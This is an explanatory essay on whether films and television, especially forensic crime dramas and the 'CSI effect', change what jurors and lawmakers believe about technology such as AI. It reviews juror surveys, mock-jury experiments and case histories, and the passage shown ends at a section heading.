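# How entertainment media shapes lawmakers' and juries' beliefs about what AI can do

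## The steps from a story to a verdict or a law

Many people get their ideas about artificial intelligence (AI) from films and television series, and researchers in media psychology, law and science policy disagree about how far those ideas affect public decisions. Jurors and legislators matter most here because their decisions bind other people. Jurors may have to weigh evidence produced by a machine, or decide who is responsible for harm a machine caused. Legislators write the rules under which companies build and sell the technology. Few people in either group have built or tested an AI system, so they must get their ideas about it elsewhere, and fiction is an obvious possible source.

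The strong form of the claim is that fiction misleads the people who judge and regulate AI, and that this leads to worse verdicts and worse laws. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report from Britain's national academy of sciences and a Cambridge research centre, makes the argument about laws. It argues that misleading stories can produce bad regulation, either because policymakers believe the stories themselves or because they respond to a public that does. False fears might lead to rules that stifle a useful technology, while false hopes might persuade a government to leave an industry alone until a bubble bursts. The report draws on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts, so it records informed opinion and does not measure the effect.

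Not everyone accepts that science fiction shapes people's beliefs about technology. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and views of AI, recounts an objection from the media researcher Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers about public fears of new technology. She called the claim a "sci-fi alibi" because scientists can use it to blame films for the public's worries instead of addressing them.

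The claim is easier to test in pieces. For a story to mislead a juror or a legislator into a different decision, four things have to happen:

1. Exposure: the person sees the portrayal, or picks it up second-hand.
2. Belief change: the portrayal alters what the person thinks the technology can do.
3. Error: the new belief is wrong by some stated benchmark, and further from the facts than the old one.
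4. Decision: the person votes or drafts differently because of the new belief.

Of these steps, exposure is the easiest to show. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey it cites, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but because this figure combines films with social media, it doesn't show how much fiction contributes.

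People can see or read a story without changing their beliefs. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, showed people conspiracy fiction and found that it did not persuade them. Even when a story does change a juror's beliefs, the verdict may stay the same. A juror with a false idea of what a laboratory can do might still convict because of a confession. The best-known argument about jurors and television treats these two steps as one. The CSI effect, named after the American series *CSI: Crime Scene Investigation*, is the claim that forensic crime drama changes what jurors expect of evidence and therefore changes verdicts. Researchers could confirm the change in expectations without finding any change in verdicts.

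### Capability beliefs and attitudes

A capability belief is what a person thinks a technology can do now or soon. It differs from an attitude, such as liking the technology, fearing it or wanting to ban it. A person may correctly believe that a face-recognition system rarely makes mistakes and oppose it for that reason, or may dread a robot uprising while believing that today's robots can barely open a door. A film could therefore frighten a legislator without changing any capability belief. The law that followed might be a poor one, but it would not rest on a factual mistake that an expert witness could correct.

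Most of the evidence concerns attitudes. The studies of ordinary people that Pintér reviews mostly measured fear of AI, support for it or opposition to it. Finding that viewers of robot films fear AI more than other people do wouldn't show whether they also overestimate what it can do.

Cultivation theory, which George Gerbner developed at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s, makes a similar distinction about the long-run effects of television. It holds that long exposure to repeated media portrayals moves viewers' picture of the world closer to those portrayals. The theory separates first-order effects, on general beliefs about the world, from second-order effects, on attitudes (Miller, 2024, *Cultivation theory*). Overestimating one's chance of becoming a crime victim would be a first-order effect, as would a changed belief about what AI can do. Because the theory concerns television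 as a whole (Museum of Broadcast Communications, *Audience Research*), an experiment with one film does not strictly test it.

Some first-order beliefs are easy to check. *Does Really One in Ten Believe Capital Punishment Exists* examined one that anyone can look up in a statute book, whether a present-day European country has the death penalty. The right answer about what AI can do changes, sometimes within months, so a standard for judging beliefs about AI needs a date. A writer in City Journal, an American policy magazine, warned against regulating AI "as if science fiction were science fact" and in the same passage asserted that progress was slowing. Test results have since climbed steeply, so a legislator who accepted the claim about slowing progress would now underrate the technology.

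A distortion is a belief about what AI can do that has moved away from the measured facts, toward either overestimating or underestimating AI, because of a portrayal in entertainment media. This definition excludes false beliefs that came from a newspaper column and beliefs that a film moved closer to the truth.

### What surveys can show

A survey can show how common a belief about what AI can do is and whether viewers hold it more often than non-viewers. It is much harder to show with a survey that viewing caused the belief. The usual obstacle is confounding, in which a third factor influences both viewing and belief and creates a link between them.

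Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they believe computers can already read emotions reliably from a face. Of these people, 400 are technology enthusiasts, of whom 60% watch science fiction and 70% hold the belief. Of the other 600, 20% watch science fiction and 40% hold the belief. Suppose also that watching science fiction has no effect on the belief, so within each group viewers and non-viewers hold it at the same rate.

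| Group | Viewers | Viewers who hold X | Non-viewers | Non-viewers who hold X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 enthusiasts | 240 | 168 (70%) | 160 | 112 (70%) |
| 600 others | 120 | 48 (40%) | 480 | 192 (40%) |
| All 1,000 | 360 | 216 (60%) | 640 | 304 (47.5%) |

The bottom row shows a gap of 12.5 percentage points between viewers and non-viewers, but science fiction caused none of it. The gap arises because two-thirds of viewers are enthusiasts, compared with a quarter of non-viewers, and enthusiasts are more likely to believe X whatever they watch. If a researcher had asked about enthusiasm, they could compare viewers and non-viewers who were equally enthusiastic and would find no gap. But a questionnaire can't ask about every difference that might matter. Beliefs may also influence viewing, since people who already believe that machines are clever may choose films about clever machines.

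Jury researchers debate whether jurors' expectations come from crime dramas (the CSI effect) or from living with modern technology (the tech effect). If people with more gadgets also watch more crime drama, a survey could seem to show a CSI effect where only the tech effect exists.

### What experiments can show

An experimenter deals with confounding by randomly assigning who sees the film, so both groups contain roughly equal numbers of enthusiasts.

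*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pools 77 experimental comparisons of film, television and radio stories, with 24,380 participants. In the 63 that tested a story against no message or an unrelated one, the stories shifted beliefs by 0.316 standard deviations, attitudes by 0.276 and behaviour by 0.21. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.316 would move the average viewer from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile of the unexposed group. Ordinary entertainment had about the same effect as drama with an educational purpose (0.241 against 0.233).

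Stories can change beliefs by a noticeable amount, but the figures support the claim about AI less strongly than they seem to. Rahmani and colleagues counted an effect as positive when beliefs moved the way the story pointed, whether or not the story was true, so their average doesn't show whether stories make beliefs less accurate. Where the expected direction was ambiguous, they recorded the size of the effect without its sign, which can only raise the average. Most of the experiments dealt with health or prejudice. Setting also seems to matter. The average effect was 0.322 in laboratories and 0.112 in the field, where the margin of error includes zero. The comparison is rough because the field studies also used different stories on different subjects. Still, a juror who half-watched a series two years ago is surely more like a participant in a field study than like a student in a laboratory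 with nothing else to look at.

A story can persuade people who know it is invented, and the usual explanation is narrative transportation, or absorption in the story. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, define it as a state in which attention, emotion and imagery all focus on the story's events. Psychologists think it weakens the audience's resistance to what the story implies. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, tested the idea with written stories, including one about a psychiatric patient who kills a girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story. In one experiment, instructions that reduced absorption also reduced this agreement. Whether readers were told that a story was fact or fiction generally made no difference. Green and Brock also cite earlier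 work in which readers came to believe false statements from a story, such as that mental illness is contagious.

None of this makes fiction uniquely dangerous. Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between stories and plain messages in the 14 comparisons where the two had equivalent content. The advantage of stories may just be that people choose to watch them.

The standard experiment on verdicts is the mock jury study, in which people who are not real jurors judge a simulated case. Researchers use it because, as *Juror characteristics on trial* explains, legal restrictions prohibit experiments on genuine jurors. A researcher can show half the participants a crime drama, present the same trial to everyone and compare the verdicts, which a survey cannot do.

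The weak point of jury simulations is realism. The best come fairly close to a trial. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* describes one that used a 53-minute video with a real judge in a real courtroom. Many others give students a page or two of text. Participants often judge alone, and *Mock Jurors' Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims* (2025), a systematic review, found no study that required jurors to deliberate before the verdict. Opinions differ on how much that matters. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* (2025) defends the shortcut by citing evidence that at most 15% of jurors change their minds during deliberation. But 15% of a jury of twelve is nearly two people, enough to turn a 10-2 split into a unanimous verdict.

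### What case histories can show

Researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to watch films, so the evidence about particular laws comes mostly from case histories, which follow one decision through its speeches, drafts and memoirs. Boine (2026), in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, argues from such histories that stories are "central drivers" of AI policy. One of these histories begins in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. It beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and that July China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", suggests that they influenced the plan's timing and ambition.

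The sequence is suggestive, but a case history can rarely offer much more. Boine acknowledges that many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, and that Canada had done so in March 2017, before the match against Ke. We also can't observe what China would have done without the Go matches. The matches were real events, so even a firm causal link would be evidence about the power of symbols in general and only indirectly about entertainment.

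Mentions of fiction in official documents need the same caution. De Cooman and Petit observe in *Asimov for Lawmakers* (2023) that many emerging AI laws mention Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that govern robots in his fiction. The stories describe these rules failing, so a drafter who had taken beliefs about what robots can do from Asimov would hardly expect the rules to work. The reference may be little more than a familiar way to open the subject. Pintér similarly describes 20 British focus groups on new technologies in which participants often brought up science fiction, but frequently as a joke or a metaphor and seldom as a source of facts.

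A persuasive case history would need a legislator who stated a belief about what AI can do and said it came from a portrayal in entertainment, evidence that the belief was false at the time, and legislative text that changed because of it. A law passed soon after a film's release, or a speech that mentions the film, is far from enough evidence.

### How juries and legislatures differ

A juror's false belief can come to light at several points before it affects a verdict. Lawyers can ask about television during voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors before a trial to find bias. The jurors then hear evidence that each side can challenge, often with experts. Finally, they have to agree on a verdict, though not always unanimously. *Greater Knowledge Enhances Complainant Credibility and Increases Jury Convictions* reports that six Australian jurisdictions accept majorities of 11-1 or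 10-2 for some offences once jurors have tried and failed to agree. Requiring agreement is also a poor safeguard against a belief that all twelve jurors picked up from the same programmes.

Legislators face no such screening. They choose their own sources, have staff who can look things up, and can summon almost anyone. When the US Congress held its first forum on AI regulation in September 2023, the guests included the chief executives of Tesla, Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Those executives knew more about AI than screenwriters do, but their companies also had products to sell.

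Legislators also differ from jurors in that they answer to voters, which complicates the four steps. The Royal Society report allows that a policymaker may respond to a story only because the public believes it. In that case, the story has changed voters' beliefs about what AI can do, while the legislator's own beliefs may be accurate. Legislators explain themselves in public, although their speeches are advocacy and they may name a film for effect. Jurors deliberate in private and usually give no reasons, so a researcher who wants to know whether a television series swayed a real jury often has only the verdict to work from.

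## Crime drama and what jurors expect: the Michigan surveys

*CSI* began on the American network CBS in 2000. *Should Judges Worry About the 'CSI Effect'?* (Cole and Dioso-Villa, 2011) traces the phrase "CSI effect" to an October 2002 article in Time magazine, which described "a growing public expectation that police labs can do everything TV labs can". The article also reported that forensic scientists worried this expectation would taint juries. Cole and Dioso-Villa counted 56 newspaper and magazine articles from 2005 that mentioned the effect, and 78 from 2006.

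The articles relied mostly on anecdotes. In the most famous, a Los Angeles jury acquitted the actor Robert Blake of murdering his wife. The prosecution had no forensic evidence against Blake, and he had tested negative for gunshot residue, so jurors had reason to doubt his guilt whether or not they watched CSI. The district attorney nevertheless called them "incredibly stupid", and commentators blamed television. The Michigan judge Donald Shelton tells another story in the National Institute of Justice's *The 'CSI Effect'* (2008), in which a juror complained that the police "didn't even dust the lawn for fingerprints".

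Prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, also surveyed their colleagues, and 38% believed they had lost at least one case despite having enough non-forensic evidence to convict. Yet Cole and Dioso-Villa point out that the same office conceded that verdicts had "not yet noticeably changed". Such a survey measures what lawyers believe about jurors, and a prosecutor who has just lost a case is unlikely to be a neutral judge of why. Cole and Dioso-Villa add that crime dramas could just as well help prosecutors, since a series with heroic forensic scientists might make jurors trust the prosecution's experts too much.

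### The Washtenaw County survey

For *A Study of Juror Expectations and Demands Concerning Scientific Evidence* (2006), Shelton and two criminologists at Eastern Michigan University, Kim and Barak, surveyed 1,027 people who reported for jury service in Washtenaw County, Michigan, between June and August 2006. The county includes the university city of Ann Arbor, and 77% of the sample reported college or postgraduate education. Everyone filled in the questionnaire before jury selection, so neither lawyers' questions nor a trial had influenced their answers.

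The first part listed 33 programmes and asked how often people watched each one, on a five-point scale from "never" to "regularly". For their main comparison, the researchers counted anyone who watched CSI at least "on occasion" as a viewer, which made 42% of respondents viewers. Nearly half of these viewers watched only on occasion.

The second part asked what evidence people would expect to see as jurors. It paired seven kinds of case ("every criminal case", murder, physical assault, rape, breaking and entering, theft, and gun crime) with seven kinds of evidence, from a victim's testimony to DNA, making 49 combinations.

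Respondents had high expectations of scientific evidence. In "every criminal case", 46% expected some scientific evidence, 36% expected fingerprints, 32% expected ballistics and 22% expected DNA. In murder cases, 74% expected some scientific evidence and 46% expected DNA. In rape cases, both figures were about 73%. Most respondents seemed to have a fair idea of which test suits which crime. For example, 71% expected fingerprints after a break-in and 77% expected ballistics in a gun case, but only 12% expected DNA in a theft case.

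In the third part, respondents read Michigan's standard instruction on the presumption of innocence and reasonable doubt, then said whether they would convict in 13 one-sentence scenarios in which the prosecution lacked some or all scientific evidence. The researchers scored each answer as 2 (would convict), 1 (would probably convict), 0 (not sure), −1 (would probably acquit) or −2 (would acquit), and compared the averages for viewers and non-viewers. The table gives ten of the 13 scenarios.

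| Scenario | Would convict | Would acquit | Viewers' average | Non-viewers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime: testimony, no scientific evidence | 21.0% | 16.2% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Any crime: circumstantial evidence only | 6.5% | 40.4% | −0.39 | −0.44 |
| Murder: testimony, no scientific evidence | 31.7% | 17.0% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Murder: circumstantial evidence only | 9.6% | 39.2% | −0.36 | −0.41 |
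| Assault: testimony, no scientific evidence | 41.5% | 11.9% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Assault: circumstantial evidence only | 12.2% | 33.5% | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Rape: victim's testimony, no scientific evidence | 14.1% | 26.0% | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| Rape: testimony, no DNA | not given | 21.5% | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Break-in: eyewitness, no fingerprints | 31.8% | 14.7% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Theft: eyewitness, no fingerprints | 31.2% | 13.4% | 0.25 | 0.16 |

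(One passage of the article swaps "guilty" and "not guilty" for the circumstantial cases. The article's discussion and the negative averages confirm the order given here.)

With a witness, more people would convict than acquit even without laboratory evidence. But far more would acquit than convict when the evidence was only circumstantial, meaning that jurors would have to infer guilt from surrounding facts. More would also acquit in rape cases that rested on the victim's word, though by a smaller margin. Shelton and colleagues note that most rape trials are about consent, which DNA can't settle, and suggest that jurors may simply hesitate when they have to choose between two people's accounts.

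### Where viewers differed

CSI viewers expected more evidence than non-viewers did. On a scale from −1 (nobody expects it) to 1 (everybody does), viewers averaged 0.71 for scientific evidence in murder cases and non-viewers 0.61, a gap of roughly 0.15 standard deviations. The two groups differed on 21 of the 49 combinations of case and evidence type. The researchers used a loose standard, counting any gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in ten. If viewing made no difference, about five combinations would meet that standard by chance, so the pattern is probably real.

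The largest gap, though, was for circumstantial evidence in "every criminal case" (0.53 against 0.34), and viewers also expected more testimony from victims. This pattern is odd if CSI caused it, because a series about laboratories should raise expectations of laboratory work most. Perhaps crime drama teaches people that trials involve a lot of evidence of every kind, or perhaps its viewers tick "yes" more readily.

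The groups barely differed in their willingness to convict, and the small differences ran against the prosecutors' theory. Viewers were, on average, slightly more willing to convict without the missing evidence in all 13 scenarios, but the difference passed the same loose test in only four. Only the gap for rape without DNA met the usual, stricter standard (one in twenty), with viewers leaning a little less toward acquittal. Shelton's 2008 summary for the National Institute of Justice reverses this result, so anyone who relies on it will wrongly think the survey found a CSI effect in rape cases.

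The sample is also large enough to put a rough limit on the size of any effect it might have missed. Given the margin of error, viewers could be at most about 0.05 points more reluctant than non-viewers to convict in circumstantial cases in general, on a scale four points wide.

### The second survey and the path analysis

Washtenaw County is richer, whiter and better educated than most places, so the researchers repeated the survey in Wayne County, which includes Detroit. *An Indirect-Effects Model of Mediated Adjudication* (Shelton, Kim and Barak, 2009) reports 1,219 valid questionnaires, collected from people called for jury service between December 2008 and February 2009. Expectations were even higher in Wayne County, where 58% expected scientific evidence in every criminal case and 42% expected DNA evidence, almost double the Washtenaw figure. The share expecting DNA evidence was 75%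 for murder cases and 89% for rape cases.

Watching crime dramas mattered less than in the earlier survey. Viewers and non-viewers differed on 13 of the 49 expectations but on none of the 13 verdict scenarios. The researchers concluded that the CSI effect on verdicts is a myth.

Their own reanalysis of the Washtenaw answers complicates that conclusion. In *Examining the "CSI-Effect" in the Cases of Circumstantial Evidence and Eyewitness Testimony*, Kim, Barak and Shelton (2009) used path analysis, a statistical method that separates direct from indirect links between two things. They found no significant direct effect of watching CSI on willingness to convict. They did find a significant indirect effect through expectations, which they call strong in the published abstract. People who watched CSI tended to expect more scientific evidence, and people who expected more tended to be less willing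 to convict without it. This indirect effect appeared when the evidence was purely circumstantial, but not when there was an eyewitness.

This is close to what prosecutors had been complaining about, but only in one type of case. In the simple averages, viewers were no more reluctant than non-viewers to convict on circumstantial evidence. The likeliest explanation is that something else about viewers made them more willing to convict and offset this reluctance. Path analysis also can't establish that viewing raised the expectations, since an interest in forensic science could equally lead people to watch CSI.

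### How much the surveys can bear

People's answers about a one-sentence case are limited evidence of how they would decide a real one, particularly because a prosecutor at trial can explain why there was no DNA to find. Roughly half of the respondents in each Washtenaw scenario said they weren't sure, which is the proper answer before a trial. Mock trials and acquittal records come closer to actual decisions.

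Confounding is also a problem. In Washtenaw County, CSI viewers were more often women, more often politically moderate and, on average, less educated. Among people with postgraduate education, 34% watched CSI, compared with 49% of those who had stopped at high school. Kim and colleagues controlled for such differences and still found no direct effect of viewing. But CSI viewers also tended to watch *Cold Case*, *Without a Trace* and *Law & Order*, so it is hard to isolate the influence of one series.

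If CSI changed what everybody expects, including people who only heard about it from friends or the news, comparing viewers with non-viewers would also miss the change, because the two groups would look alike. Neither survey can show that expectations *rose*, although the researchers often write as if they did. To show that, they would need to have asked similar people the same questions before 2000. Comparing the two counties' results doesn't solve this, because the surveys differ in population as well as date.

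It's also unclear how many of these expectations were mistaken. Expecting DNA evidence at a trial may reflect a belief about what laboratories can do, or only a view that the police should have tried. In Wayne County the researchers did ask about capability, and 71% of respondents thought the local police had DNA analysis available. They reported that figure for the whole sample, without separating viewers from non-viewers or checking it against what the local laboratories could do. So the surveys give decent evidence that CSI viewers expect slightly more, but very little on whether the programme left them with false beliefs.

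### The tech effect

In 2006, Shelton and colleagues proposed the tech effect to explain jurors' high expectations without relying on CSI. The idea is that people who live among computers, mobile phones and news of scientific advances expect the police to use modern science too. On this view the expectations are reasonable, and prosecutors should meet them or explain why they can't. Cole and Dioso-Villa conclude that jurors should expect more from forensic science than their grandparents did. Only the part of any increase that exceeds real scientific progress could then count as a harmful CSI effect.

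In 2006, however, the tech effect was a guess made after the fact to explain a result, and the questionnaire had no questions about technology. The Wayne County survey included some, and Shelton and colleagues used it to test the idea. For each of four measures of people's habits, they counted how many of the 49 expectations it was linked to after adjusting for age, sex, race, education, income and other characteristics.

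| Measure | Expectations linked to it (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Watching crime and justice programmes of all kinds | 32 |
| Having a mobile phone with internet access | 19 |
| Watching CSI and similar dramas | 10 |
| Getting crime news from a range of media | 8 |

The researchers used internet phones to distinguish between people because mobile phones in general were too common (92% had one). The result for phones favours the tech effect, and the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, reported it as a "BlackBerry effect". But the researchers also counted the first row of the table, which covers television, as support for the tech effect. The table is at least as good evidence that crime programmes in general shape jurors, and that CSI was only the most famous of them. The definition of the tech effect adds to the confusion, since it includes "the increased use of crime stories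 as a vehicle to dramatize those advances".

Analyzing each measure separately is also a problem, because the phone and television results may each partly reflect the other. Including both in one analysis would have been the obvious way to test the two explanations against each other. The number of significant links is also a poor guide to their size. These results concern expectations, so they don't show whether technology changes anyone's verdict. A later conference abstract, *Juror Expectations for Scientific Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Shelton, Barak and Kim, 2012), reports that the merged data from both counties support the tech effect, but the Washtenaw half contains no questions about devices.

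In a separate online experiment, reported in *Jurors' Expectations and Decision-Making*, Lodge and Zloteanu (2020) randomly assigned 92 people to read a made-up news article about police computers, advances in forensic testing or a charity event. Participants then judged a burglary and a murder. The articles made no detectable difference to their verdicts or their confidence in them. The researchers suggest that both effects may have faded as forensic science lost its novelty.

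That is more than the experiment can support. With about 30 people per group, it could easily miss a modest effect, and most participants thought both defendants were guilty, which left little room for verdicts to change. Both cases also included forensic evidence (a fingerprint in one, DNA in the other), whereas the tech effect is about what jurors do when such evidence is missing. Reading one short article is also a poor substitute for years of living with technology. The tech effect is plausible but still lacks good evidence. One partial test on expectations had mixed results, and one weak test on verdicts found no effect.

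Shelton and colleagues eventually combined their findings in what they call an indirect-effects model, in which no single influence decides a verdict. Technology, the mass media and the courts' own belief in the CSI effect act on one another and on jurors, along with factors such as class, race and the complexity of the case. The model is a sensible warning against simple explanations, but it makes few predictions. The researchers take media effects "as a given", and it's hard to think of a survey result that would count against the model.

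In a survey that Shelton and colleagues cite, 79% of prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges thought that forensic television had influenced jury decisions. Some prosecutors now ask prospective jurors what they watch, or call a technician to testify that the police looked for fingerprints and found none. Forensic television may therefore have changed trials by changing what lawyers believe about jurors, even if it had little effect on jurors themselves.

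## Crime drama and verdicts: mock trials, acquittal rates and court rulings

The Michigan surveys mostly measured what people expected before any trial, but prosecutors were complaining about verdicts. Researchers have looked for a change in verdicts by giving mock jurors a case to decide and by counting acquittals before and after *CSI* began. The change they should look for depends on which CSI effect they mean, because Cole and Dioso-Villa found six different claims under that name in press coverage.

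| Name | Who changes | Claimed change |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prosecutor's effect | Jurors | They acquit people they would have convicted if CSI had never existed |
| Weak prosecutor's effect | Prosecutors | They compensate for weak or missing forensic evidence, for example by asking jurors about television |
| Defendant's effect | Jurors | They find forensic experts more credible |
| Producer's effect | Jurors | They know more science |
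| Educator's effect | Students | They want careers in forensic science |
| Police chief's effect | Criminals | They wear gloves or pour bleach to avoid leaving traces |

Each effect is named after the side that tends to claim it exists, so the "defendant's effect" is one that defence lawyers complain about and that would help the prosecution.

Two of the claims predict wrong verdicts, either because jurors demand forensic evidence that the case doesn't need or because they trust forensic evidence too readily. These errors would push verdicts in opposite directions, but both could come from the same false belief about what laboratories can do. Ley, Jankowski and Brewer (2012) sampled episodes of CSI and reported that the investigators looked for DNA in 86% of them and usually found it. A juror who believed this portrayal might hold missing DNA against the prosecution in one trial and treat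 a DNA match as infallible in another.

Cole and Dioso-Villa warn against "hypothesis swapping", or using evidence for one of these claims to support another. The Maricopa County prosecutors did this when they showed that they had changed their own behaviour and concluded from this that television was changing justice.

### Mock trials

In one of the first tests, reported in *CSI Effect*, Podlas (2006) gave 306 college students a rape case in which the defendant said the woman had consented. The case neither included nor needed forensic evidence, and the legally correct verdict was not guilty. Regular viewers of forensic dramas did not differ significantly from other students in their verdicts, and were no more likely to give reasons that might have come from CSI. Podlas concluded that the programme does not cause improper acquittals.

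The case was a poor choice for testing that conclusion. When acquittal is the correct verdict, no juror can acquit improperly, and a programme that made jurors harder to convince could hardly change the verdicts. The students' reasons are better evidence than their verdicts. In a second experiment, 538 mock jurors discussed two other cases in small groups. Forensic evidence was again unnecessary, and Podlas found no sign that CSI viewers acquitted when the evidence warranted a conviction.

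Schweitzer and Saks (2007), in *The CSI Effect*, tested whether CSI viewers demand too much of forensic evidence or trust it too much. In the study, 48 college students read a trial transcript. The case was weak apart from a forensic scientist's testimony that a hair from the crime scene matched the defendant's under a microscope. Of the students who watched CSI, 18% would have convicted, compared with 29% of those who didn't.

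Prosecutors feared a gap like that, but the sample was far too small to establish it. Even if the students divided evenly into viewers and non-viewers, the margin of error on the 11-point gap would be about 24 points either way. Reliably detecting a real gap of that size would have required about 230 people in each group. The result does not rule out a large effect, though it is often cited as evidence that viewing makes no difference to verdicts.

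Schweitzer and Saks found more clearly that CSI viewers considered the forensic testimony less believable than non-viewers did. Viewers of general crime programmes did not differ from non-viewers in this way. Schweitzer and Saks suggest that a microscope may look unimpressive to people used to television laboratories. The CSI viewers judged the testimony more accurately than non-viewers, because the expert in the transcript overstated what a hair comparison can prove. Cole and Dioso-Villa also describe a similar experiment with 140 students, in which CSI viewers were more alert to possible flaws in a forensic test.

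These results count against the idea that crime drama makes jurors too trusting, though jurors can be too trusting for other reasons. Holland & Hart, an American law firm, describes a simulated terrorism trial in which Goodman-Delahunty and Tait (2017) found that people with higher expectations of forensic science trusted it more or examined it less carefully. The firm adds that these expectations generally don't depend on what people watch.

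Lodge and Zloteanu's made-up news articles did not change verdicts, but the study found a hint of excessive trust in forensic evidence. Participants who had read about advances in forensic testing rated hair and fibre evidence as more reliable than participants who had read about a charity event did. The researchers compared ratings for five kinds of evidence, so one such difference could easily arise by chance, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

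The research isn't unanimous. In a 2013 experiment, Mancini found that people who watched more crime drama gave fewer guilty verdicts than people who watched more crime documentaries, although the two groups had similar attitudes to the evidence. Lodge and Zloteanu also cite a 2016 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Eatley, Hueston and Price, who concluded that the CSI effect has had an appreciable influence on criminal justice by changing what jurors expect. Because their conclusion is about expectations, it fits the small differences in the Michigan surveys and doesn't conflict with the mostly negative results on verdicts.

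Nearly all these experimenters randomized only the evidence or nothing, and asked people what they watched. Their comparisons of viewers with non-viewers therefore have the same confounding problem as a survey.

### Viewers who believe what they see

Measuring only how many hours people watch crime drama could hide a real effect on verdicts. Some people watch it as a guide to police work, and others watch it to laugh at the mistakes. Suppose half of heavy viewers believe what they see and become ten percentage points less likely to convict without DNA, while the other half grow wary of forensic claims and become ten points more likely to convict without it. Heavy viewers' average conviction rate in such cases would then match everyone else's. Researchers could separate the two groups by also asking viewers how realistic they find television.

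In 2017, Canadian psychologists ran a mock trial with 282 American adults, recruited online and eligible for jury service. Each participant read one of six versions of a transcript, about eight pages long, from a trial for the murder of a jogger in a city park. The prosecution relied on a DNA match, a fingerprint match or an eyewitness, and the evidence was either strong or weak. The weak fingerprint evidence, for example, came from an inexperienced technician who was less sure of the match. After giving a verdict, participants rated how closely television resembles real life.

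The more realistic participants thought television was, the more often they voted guilty, and the kind of evidence made no detectable difference to this pattern. Under the prosecutors' theory, those who thought television realistic should have convicted less often when there was no DNA evidence. The effect was modest. The researchers' estimate implies that a score ten points higher on the realism scale would raise the chance of a guilty vote from 45%, the overall rate among participants, to about 55%.

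People who scored higher on the new measure, which asked how realistic they found television, were more likely to reach verdicts that favored the prosecution. This link may have little to do with crime drama. The questionnaire asked about television in general, including romances, and people who found it realistic also thought more highly of DNA, fingerprint and eyewitness evidence. Perhaps people who scored high on the scale were more trusting in general, and so more likely to believe a prosecutor. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found no direct effect of perceived realism on verdicts, although people who thought crime drama was realistic gave more weight to the prosecution's DNA evidence.

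The 2017 results also suggest that people commonly trust forensic evidence too much, regardless of how realistic they find television. Jurors were far more likely to convict on strong eyewitness evidence than on weak, but they convicted about equally often on strong and weak fingerprint evidence. Those who found television realistic were no worse at telling strong evidence from weak.

### From twelve opinions to one verdict

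A real jury has to combine twelve opinions, and in principle this can magnify a small bias. Suppose that each of 12 jurors leans guilty with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least seven favour guilt on the first ballot is

P = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, added up over k = 7, 8, …, 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from 12. The table shows what happens if crime drama lowers p from 0.70 to 0.65. The five-point drop is only an illustration, since no experiment described here has established an effect of that size.

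| Each juror's chance of leaning guilty | Majority for guilt | Even split | Majority for acquittal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.65 | 79% | 13% | 8% |

When a case is fairly close, a five-point drop in each juror's chance of voting guilty can lower the chance of a guilty majority on the first ballot by more than nine points and make juries that start out favouring acquittal about twice as common. But if each juror's chance of voting guilty falls from 90% to 85%, the chance of a guilty majority barely moves, from 99.9% to 99.5%.

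Real jurors aren't independent, because they all hear the same witnesses. Suppose the main witness is convincing in half of trials, where each juror leans guilty with probability 0.90, and unconvincing in the other half, where the probability is 0.50. The average is still 0.70, but a guilty majority now forms in only 69% of trials. If crime drama lowers both probabilities by five points, the figure falls to 63%. This loss of about six and a half points is smaller than the nine and a half points lost with independent jurors. If all twelve jurors always leaned the same way, combining their votes would not magnify the effect, and the loss would be exactly five points.

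Deliberation can preserve a bias or reduce it. Final verdicts often follow the majority on the first ballot, so a bias that changes which side has the majority may well change the verdict. But a majority of seven jurors still has to persuade the other five, and a juror who says the police should have found DNA may have to defend that claim. A few determined jurors can also prevent any verdict.

Klentz, Winters and Chapman (2020), in *The CSI Effect and the impact of DNA evidence on mock jurors*, asked 178 students to judge a breaking-and-entering case before and after deliberating. The case included DNA evidence that pointed to guilt, DNA evidence that pointed to innocence, or no DNA evidence. Before deliberation, students who watched a lot of crime drama rated the defendant as less guilty than other students did, except when the DNA pointed to guilt, where viewing made no difference. This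 small effect on ratings weakened after the students discussed the case. Viewing did not affect verdicts before or after deliberation.

Klentz and colleagues also analysed what the students said. Heavy viewers did not match the CSI effect's predictions in how they discussed DNA or how often they mentioned missing evidence. The analysis is useful because discussion is how one viewer's mistaken belief might spread to the rest of a jury. However, the experiment had nine combinations of viewing and evidence, with only about 20 students in each on average, so it could have missed modest effects on verdicts. The ratings are the best evidence in these experiments for the prosecutors' theory, but they measure students' opinions, not juries' decisions.

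### Acquittals before and after *CSI*

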